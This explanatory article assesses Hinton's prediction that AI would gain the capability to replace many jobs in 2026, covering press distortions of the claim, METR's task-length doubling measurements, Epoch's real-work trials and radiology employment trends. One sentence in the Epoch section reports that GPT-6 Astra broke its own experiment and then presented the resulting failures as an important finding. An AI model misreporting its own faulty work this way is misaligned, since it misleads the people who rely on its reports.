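# Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace many more jobs in 2026

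## What exactly did Hinton predict for 2026?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and one of the people most responsible for the neural networks behind current artificial intelligence (AI). On 28 December 2025 he told CNN that in 2026 AI would have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs". News outlets reported the remark over the following days, often as a forecast that AI would actually replace those jobs within the year. Whether Hinton was right depends a good deal on whether the prediction is taken to be about AI's capabilities or about the jobs it replaces.

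### Hinton and his departure from Google

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. It learns from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others. Hinton has worked on such networks since the 1970s, through long periods when most of his field preferred other methods. In 1985 he and two colleagues invented the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns on its own to recognise characteristic features in data. A year later he helped to popularise backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connections. In 2012 he and two of his students built AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its victory in a major competition drew much of the field to neural networks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded him and the physicist John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made this kind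 of machine learning possible.

Hinton also worked for Google from 2013 until May 2023. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He denied leaving to criticise the company, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his statement that it "has acted very responsibly". That same week he gave an interview to the CNN presenter Jake Tapper, which Korn wrote up in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*. His main fear was losing control over systems smarter than people, but he was already worried about jobs.

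This record is a good reason to listen to Hinton on what neural networks will be able to do, but a weaker reason to defer to him on what employers will do with them, which is a question of economics. He has been wrong about jobs before. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* points out that AI has since become entrenched in medical imaging, yet demand for radiologists has risen.

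### The interview

The transcript of CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) dates the interview to Sunday 28 December 2025, though many people place it in January 2026, probably because reports of it were still appearing then. Tapper, again the interviewer, reminded Hinton that he had called 2025 a pivotal year for AI and asked, "What do you think we're going to see in 2026?" Hinton (2025) had made that remark in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, a TIME essay published seventeen days before the interview, citing advances in video generation, mathematics and software engineering, record investment, and growing awareness of the problems AI might bring.

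Hinton's reply to Tapper takes nine sentences and contains four separate claims:

- AI would "get even better" in 2026.
- It would have the capability to replace many jobs. It could already replace jobs in call centres, he said, and was "going to be able to replace many other jobs".
- The length of the tasks it can do doubles about every seven months. In coding, it had gone from a minute's worth of work to projects of about an hour.
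- "In a few years' time" it would do software projects that last for months, and very few people would then be needed for them.

The claims about improvement and capability can be judged at the end of 2026, since Tapper had asked about that year. The remark about call centres could be judged immediately, because Hinton was describing what AI could already do. He presented the doubling as an existing trend. That trend is based on other researchers' measurements, and a single year can only show whether it is continuing. It is too early to judge the software claim.

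Hinton's figures give a rough date for when AI could do projects that take months. If AI can now do tasks of length L, and that length doubles every seven months, then after t months it can do tasks of length L × 2^(t/7). Starting from one hour in December 2025, the formula gives about 3.3 hours after twelve months, a little under half a working day. A month of full-time work is around 170 hours, which takes 7.4 doublings, or 52 months. A three-month project takes 9 doublings, or 63 months. So "a few years" would mean somewhere between the spring of 2030 and the spring of 2031, if the trend holds for that long.

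The capability claim does not follow from the doubling alone, and Hinton did not explain how he got from coding projects of a few hours to "many, many jobs" in 2026. One plausible link is that some jobs consist largely of short, separate tasks. A call to a call centre, for example, usually lasts minutes, so AI that can only manage short tasks might still handle most of the calls. But Hinton may have had something else in mind.

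The only occupations Hinton named were call centre work and software engineering. He gave no unemployment rate and did not say how many jobs he meant by "many", so anyone scoring the prediction has to choose their own threshold.

### Being able to replace a worker, and replacing one

A receptionist at a dental practice books appointments, sends reminders, answers the phone and takes payments. She also deals with whoever is at the desk, including patients who arrive in pain without an appointment.

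Suppose AI could handle the bookings, the reminders and half of the phone calls for a dentist's receptionist. Her job then has considerable *exposure* to AI, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. AI has the *capability to replace* her only if it could do all the front-desk work well enough to stand in for her, whether or not any dentist has used it that way. *Displacement* happens if the dentist dismisses her because AI does the work, or hires nobody when she retires. If she stays and looks after the people in the waiting room while AI takes the routine calls, the result is *augmentation*, meaning AI helps her do more or better work without taking over the job.

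Employers may keep workers whose jobs AI can do, or replace workers with AI that can't do their jobs. The dentist might have software that could run the desk but keep the receptionist because patients like her. Or he might believe a salesman, dismiss her, and find out within a month that the software can't cope with the patient in pain.

Exposure is the easiest of these to mistake for something stronger, and the same CNN broadcast contains an example. After Hinton had left, Tapper told viewers that an MIT study had found that AI "could replace" a tenth of the American workforce right now. He almost certainly meant the Iceberg Index, which measures how far AI's abilities overlap with the skills used in each occupation. MIT explains in its notes on the index that a score of 12% means an overlap with skills worth 12% of an occupation's wages, "not 12% of jobs", and that the index does not estimate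 job losses. The score for the whole American labour market is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion in wages. It could be that high even if AI could do about 12% of every job but could not fully do any of them. Fortune (2025) also reported the figure, with the caveat that it does not predict that jobs will disappear on any timetable.

### How reports changed the claim

The most common change was to report that AI would replace jobs, when Hinton had said it would be able to. Landymore's Futurism article, *Godfather of AI Warns That It Will Replace Many More Jobs*, made this change in its headline, which ends with the words "This Year", but quoted Hinton's sentence about capabilities correctly in the text. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Job Losses* (2026) altered the quotation itself, changing "going to be able to replace" to "will replace", under a headline about widespread unemployment by 2026. Similarly,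 Hinton had said that AI was able to replace call centre jobs, but Alleyne (2025), in *A Stark Warning*, wrote that it already had.

Alleyne and IBTimes UK's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns 2026 Could See Millions of Jobs* both attributed to Hinton a warning about millions of jobs, but he did not say "millions" in the interview. Tapper said it once in his opening remarks and again after Hinton had gone, and the reports may have taken it from him. Alleyne also equated the 12% in the MIT study with 151 million workers, but 151 million is the size of the study's entire simulated workforce. Business Today's *2026 likely to be the year 'jobless boom' begins* (2025) credited Hinton with a phrase that is not in the transcript.

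Coverage also changed the dates of Hinton's predictions. Storyboard18 opened its report with a prediction of significant job losses by 2026, "particularly in software engineering", although further down it correctly said the months-long projects were a few years away.

News coverage was least accurate about the seven-month figure. Baab (2025), in *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning*, wrote that every several months models complete tasks in half the time they needed before. IBTimes UK likewise described systems completing tasks "in half the time every few months". Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reported the doubling correctly but illustrated it with AI doing in minutes what used to take an hour. The halved times and Ma's example describe AI getting faster at work it can already do, but Hinton was describing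 AI becoming able to do longer tasks that it previously could not do at all. A program that can write only one-minute pieces of code gets no closer to taking over a project by writing them faster.

Much of what the reporters added resembles things Hinton has said elsewhere, but he did not attach those statements to 2026. In June 2025 he said on a podcast that for mundane intellectual labour "AI will replace everyone", and CP24's *‘Godfather of AI’ says intellectually mundane jobs will disappear* (2025) listed call centre workers and paralegals as the workers he thought most at risk. In the TIME essay he expected AI to replace most jobs of that kind, and he has also spoken of massive unemployment.

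### What would count as evidence

The table lists what evidence would support or weaken each of the four claims. The last row is the headline version, which Hinton did not assert on CNN but which many people remember as his prediction.

| Claim | Due by the end of 2026? | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves during 2026 | Yes | New models clearly beat the best models of December 2025 on the same tests | Scores stall |
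| AI has the capability to replace many jobs | Yes | In many occupations AI handles a full workload, awkward cases included, to the standard employers accept from a person | AI keeps failing at parts of the work that those jobs cannot do without |
| Task length doubles about every seven months | In part: a year covers about 1.7 doublings | At a fixed success rate, the longest tasks AI can do grow about 3.3-fold in twelve months | Growth falls well short of that |
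| AI does months-long software projects and very few people are needed | No: around 2030 on his figures | AI completes such projects, and employers staff them with far fewer people | AI cannot complete them by then, or it can and employers still need many people |
| AI replaces many workers in 2026 (the headline version) | Yes | Many people lose jobs, or employers stop hiring, because AI does the work | Employment in the affected occupations holds up against similar occupations that AI has not reached |

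The claim that AI would improve is easy to satisfy, and few people in the field would have bet against it. The capability claim is much harder to test. The unemployment rate, for example, cannot settle it. MIT Media Lab notes about the Iceberg study that unemployment and economic output measure outcomes only after the adjustment has happened. If AI became able to run dentists' front desks in June 2026 but no dentist bought the software until the following year, the 2026 employment figures would be the same as if the software did not work.

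Better evidence would come from employers who have tried it. If a company runs its customer service without people for a year and its customers are served at least as well, it has shown that AI can do that work. Layoff announcements are much weaker evidence, because companies cut staff for many reasons and sometimes hire people back. If no employer replaces workers in a job with AI, that is some evidence that AI can't do the job, and it grows stronger with time, since some employers would presumably try AI if it could do the job for a small fraction of the wage. One year is probably too short for this to be strong evidence.

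Testing the headline version requires evidence of what caused job losses as well as how many there were. Augmentation complicates this because AI that assists one worker can displace another. A dentist who owns two practices might find that one receptionist can cover both if AI answers the phones, and dismiss the other. AI would then have displaced a worker even though it could not have run either desk alone. So AI could cause job losses in 2026 without having the capability Hinton described, and it could also gain that capability without causing the losses.

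## Does the length of tasks AI can do double every seven months?

The seven-month figure that Hinton gave on CNN comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The figure has held up as an average over those six years, but estimates for recent years are nearer four months, so Hinton understated the pace.

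METR measured only how well models do on self-contained problems, mostly in programming, that a computer can mark. But according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people often share METR's chart of the trend online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of results that METR updates as it tests new models. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or at another stated rate.

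Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as saying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run thirty times faster.

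METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. Their attempts took 2,529 hours in total. For each task, the researchers averaged the times of the people who succeeded. They had no timings for 21 of the tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

Next, each model attempted each task about eight times. Models failed more often on longer tasks, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

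P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log m))

Here m is the task's length in minutes, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When m equals h, the part in brackets is zero, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success. For o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, h came to 110 minutes.

Finally, the researchers plotted every model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same distance. The points lay close to a straight line, so the doubling time had been roughly constant:

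H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. The slope of the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years.

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would much prefer this to an even chance on every task, because once he knows which tasks the model always fails, he can give those to a person.

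### From seven months to less than four

The first paper already showed signs of acceleration, since o3 was well above the long-run line. In January 2026, METR revised its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but for models released since 2023 it was only 131 days, or 4.3 months.

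Some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. Switching to the new ones lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. A rough check using two models still gives a similar doubling time. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one about every five months.

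According to a forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the January data show tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success) accounted for a sizeable share of computing spending.

No slowdown had appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time was roughly 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both figures are second-hand, from the news site The Information.

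| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (6.5 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| METR, November 2026, as reported by Faisal | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

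Press accounts of the update misstated the doubling time in METR's original chart. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both gave it as four months, but it was seven.

Hinton's claim about the doubling can be partly checked against 2026 alone. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured had a horizon of about five hours. Doubling every seven months would raise that to about 16 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she guessed 24 hours, allowing for some acceleration. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, already thought that guess much too conservative, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Anthropic had released it only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's reported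 horizon is eight times the five hours of December 2025. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between, but 2026 would fall short of Hinton's trend only if the comparison overstated growth by more than a factor of two.

It is less clear whether the acceleration extends beyond programming. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI ability. The three measures that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

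### When would AI reach a month-long project?

Hinton told Tapper that AI could do coding projects of about an hour. Nine days earlier, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the model's horizon as four hours and 50 minutes. The estimate was very uncertain, but even the bottom of METR's range was 110 minutes. Hinton's figure is close to the 56 minutes METR had measured for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the spring of 2025, so he may have been remembering a figure from then.

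The difference matters because every later date depends on the starting point. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours. If AI can now do tasks that take H₀ hours, reaching month-long tasks takes log₂(167/H₀) doublings. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time until AI can do them.

| Horizon in December 2025 | Doublings needed | Wait if d is 7 months | Wait if d is 3.6 months |
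|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (Hinton's figure) | 7.4 | 52 months (spring 2030) | 27 months (spring 2028) |
| 5 hours (roughly METR's figure) | 5.1 | 35 months (late 2028) | 18 months (mid-2027) |

On the more recent numbers, AI would be able to do a one-month software task in mid-2027, almost three years earlier than on Hinton's numbers, and a three-month project around the end of 2027. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which is consistent with Hinton's "few years".

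These dates assume that growth continues at the same rate. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and the exponential fitted much better for models up to March 2025. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so a good fit is only moderate evidence that the trend will hold for the next five doublings.

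### How reliable are the measurements of long tasks?

METR knows less about how long people take on longer tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and used estimates for the rest. Hiring an expert for a week to time a single task is expensive, and some experts fail to complete the task.

The test was also becoming too easy. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 few were left. Cotra reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Newsroom America reports that the November update includes much longer tasks, though it describes their lengths as estimates too.

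Errors in the human times could in principle undermine the trend. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by recalculating METR's results with the uncertainty in those times included. The original analysis had treated each task's human time as exact and ignored failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

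The doubling time is much more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If every horizon were really 2.3 times shorter, AI would be able to do month-long tasks 1.2 doublings later, which is about four months at the recent rate and eight at Hinton's. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true growth would presumably be faster than METR's estimate.

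The doubling time could still mislead if some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how hard tasks of each length are for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose with length between two and 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of that range in 2023, so estimates that start there probably overstate how quickly the underlying ability improved. But the best models' horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and they have grown at least as fast since.

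METR's task lengths also depend on who is timed. Its contractors start each task without knowing the code, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real changes to make to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A five-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee between 17 minutes and an hour. The shorter time is the relevant one for an employer deciding whether to replace that employee.

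### Is succeeding half the time enough?

Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of his tasks. Kwa and colleagues also measured the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the length at 50%. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

The 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in the original paper, so AI does reach higher reliability, but later. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% one, which is a gap of two doublings. At Hinton's rate, AI would therefore reach 80% success on a month-long task about 14 months after it reached 50%, or about seven months after at the recent rate.

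METR's curve also gives a rough estimate of the task lengths a model could handle at still higher success rates. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, then β in the formula equals 1, and the odds of success are the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. A model with a five-hour 50% horizon would have odds of four to one, or an 80% chance, on a 75-minute task. It would reach 95% on tasks of about 16 minutes and 99% on tasks of about three minutes. A model with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% on tasks of about 24 minutes.

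This may connect Hinton's doubling to jobs like call centre work. A call centre needs AI that almost never fails at a ten-minute problem, rather than AI that can work on one problem for a week, and on this curve the two abilities improve together. But the calculation extends the curve far beyond its data and applies a trend in programming to phone calls. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure horizons even at a 95% success rate. METR says that measuring them at 99% would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

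Small differences in reliability matter a lot in a call centre. Suppose AI answered 97% of customers' questions correctly, with its mistakes falling at random. If each customer asked five questions, only about 86% would get correct answers to all five (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). At 10,000 calls a day, about 1,400 customers would get at least one wrong answer.

Data from inside AI companies point to a large gap between METR's tasks and real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons from real research work at OpenAI and Google with those METR's trend would imply for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model available in September 2026, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours from the trend, but it works out to about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and nine in Google's. He adds that OpenAI's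 figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

Naam estimated the implied horizons in this comparison by converting from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR did not measure them, and the conversion adds error. The companies' tasks may also include some that nobody could have done. If 15% of them were impossible, AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. Neither problem seems likely to fully explain a factor of 33. The exact ratio is probably unreliable, but the gap is good evidence that METR's hours don't apply to ordinary work at these companies.

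### Work that a computer cannot mark

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite result, which many tasks in real jobs lack. In March 2025, METR noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the models of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. Much of that work resembles what the dentist's receptionist does at her desk.

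Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, especially when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. But they improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that AI can come to do messy work too, though later than clean work. However, all of these tasks were still tidy enough for a computer to score.

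The November update also included work that people had to judge. Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Most workers never face such demanding tasks, so the results are weak evidence about call centres. But they show that a model with a horizon of about a week on programming tasks can still produce nothing that an expert wants to use.

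Programming has a similar problem. Automatic tests check whether code does what it should, but the people who maintain a project also care whether the next programmer will understand it and whether it follows the project's conventions. A change might fix a bug by copying 200 lines from another file, pass every test, and leave the maintainers with two copies to keep in step for years. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, but gives no details of the comparison. METR's own statement is consistent with this but less specific: AI's performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. So a real employer would send back some of the work METR counts as successful, and somebody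 would have to spend time finding out which. This doesn't settle whether software teams need fewer programmers.

In a more realistic test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The trial covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch scored the results against a list of what it would require from an employee, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over to AI.

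In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Some faults were basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. The models did better at coding and data analysis, which matches the pattern in METR's results.

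Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November. All six also fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch is a single research organisation, and its work probably demands more judgement than most office jobs, so AI might do better elsewhere. A score of 65% also doesn't mean AI could take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and an employee still has to find and fix whatever is wrong. But the score leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work, though its staff still have the other tasks to do.

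## Why can a job survive when AI can do its tasks?

In 2016, Hinton advised that we stop training radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other medical images, because he expected AI to outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. He told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that this was "completely obvious", and Chicago Booth Review quotes him comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. Ten years later, AI can read some kinds of scan as well as a radiologist or better, but American hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

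### Ten years of radiology

Counts of American radiologists differ, but they all show growth. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that a Yale group found 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a 12% increase. The American College of Radiology puts the growth at 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Nationally, most of the growth only kept pace with the population, as the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022.

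Employers want more radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 job postings for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. That is about one posting for every five practising radiologists, though the count comes from a recruitment site and may include duplicates. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. The 9% is imprecise because the survey covered only about 177 radiologists. The longer trend is clearer, as Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts average income in 2025 at 48% above its 2015 level, presumably without adjusting for inflation.

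Hospitals also kept training radiologists, offering 1,449 residency positions in 2025, up from 1,090 in 2010. Someone who began a five-year residency in 2016 despite Hinton's warning would have finished in 2021, at the end of his five-year forecast, and had little trouble finding work.

Some of the vacancies exist because radiologists are leaving. ACR reports that the share who quit the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, which would be about 950 people a year in a workforce of 38,000. Researchers also disagree about whether Americans are having more scans. The Harvard economist David Cutler and his colleagues argued in 2026 that declining use of imaging had let the country manage without more radiologists. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports the reply from the Neiman Institute, a research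 body linked to ACR, that Cutler's group relied heavily on a study that ended in 2016 and that Medicare patients have had substantially more CT and MRI scans since then. Radiologists stand to gain from reports of a shortage, but the institute's data are newer. They also show that patients wait much longer for someone to read a scan than they did a decade ago, which falling demand would not easily explain.

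### What Hinton concedes

In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Predicting that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise, but his advice to stop training people depended on much that was outside it.

The prediction has been fairly accurate. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. But clearance doesn't mean a device outperforms a doctor. Some of these tools only draft reports or move urgent scans to the front of the queue.

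In 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis when he made his prediction about radiologists, and had expected change too soon, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. In a June 2026 interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had been "way early" and gave two reasons. He had expected fewer radiologists, but cheaper readings had led to more scans. He also hadn't known what radiologists do, because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job interpreting scans without ever speaking to patients.

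Hinton still thinks AI will read nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few very tricky ones, and that radiologists will go on doing other things, such as discussing treatments. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure. This claim is much weaker than the one he made in 2016, and it has no date, so the events of any particular year couldn't prove it wrong.

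### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on what AI does to a radiologist's work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that system or one with AI. In the AI group, the software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, then helped them spot possible cancers.

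The AI group did at least as well on every main measure. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in that group and 73.8% in the other. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both. The researchers were most concerned about interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds after the screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result showed that AI screening was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

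*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists did 44.2% less reading. Since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the system could have reduced the reading by at most about half. A 44% reduction implies that close to nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of the previous two.

In the trial, AI took over a large part of a skilled task with no measurable loss of quality. But the design required a radiologist to look at every image, so the trial could not show whether AI can screen alone. It also did not track what happened to anyone's job. A clinic could use the saved hours to read other scans, or it could employ fewer radiologists. Sánchez adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody knows whether detecting the extra cancers will save lives.

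### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists explain the survival of radiology jobs by distinguishing jobs from tasks. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, quoted in Chicago Booth Review, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe most jobs as "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". Besides reading a scan to detect an abnormality, a radiologist checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, tells the other doctors and signs the report.

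A job can survive when its tasks are hard to separate. If a hospital could separate reading scans from a radiologist's other work, it could give all the reading to AI and employ fewer people for the rest. Often it can't, or can't do so cheaply, because doing one task gives a person what she needs for another. A surgeon who calls with a question about a shadow on the liver wants to talk to whoever studied the image. A dentist's receptionist knows which patients are afraid of the drill partly because she took their calls.

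Tasks are much harder to separate in some jobs than in others, even within one occupation. Hinton's former student had a job that was almost all reading scans, and AI would threaten that job long before it threatened the job of a radiologist who spends her mornings doing procedures.

A job may survive for four reasons even when AI can do some of its tasks: the remaining tasks become the bottleneck, demand for the work grows as its price falls, somebody has to be liable for mistakes, and firms reorganise slowly. Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others.

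### The tasks that remain

Suppose a radiologist spends half of her day reading scans and half on everything else, and AI takes over the reading entirely, at no cost. She can now handle twice as many patients, because each one takes half as much of her time. She cannot handle three times as many, however good the AI becomes. In general, if AI takes over a share s of the hours in a job, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most

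1 / (1 − s)

With s at 80% the limit is five, and at 90% it is ten. While s is small, large improvements in AI have little effect on the number of people an employer needs. As s approaches 100%, the change becomes very fast. Raising s from 90% to 95% of the hours doubles what one worker can do, as much as raising it from zero to 50%.

The bottleneck can also be in somebody else's job. AI can't read a scan until a radiologic technologist has taken it, so faster reading won't shorten the wait for a scan in the San Francisco Bay Area, where technologists are scarce. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones and O'Donnell, 2026) reports that the area has about 2,920 technologists, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have, and that employers made about one hire for every four postings over the past year.

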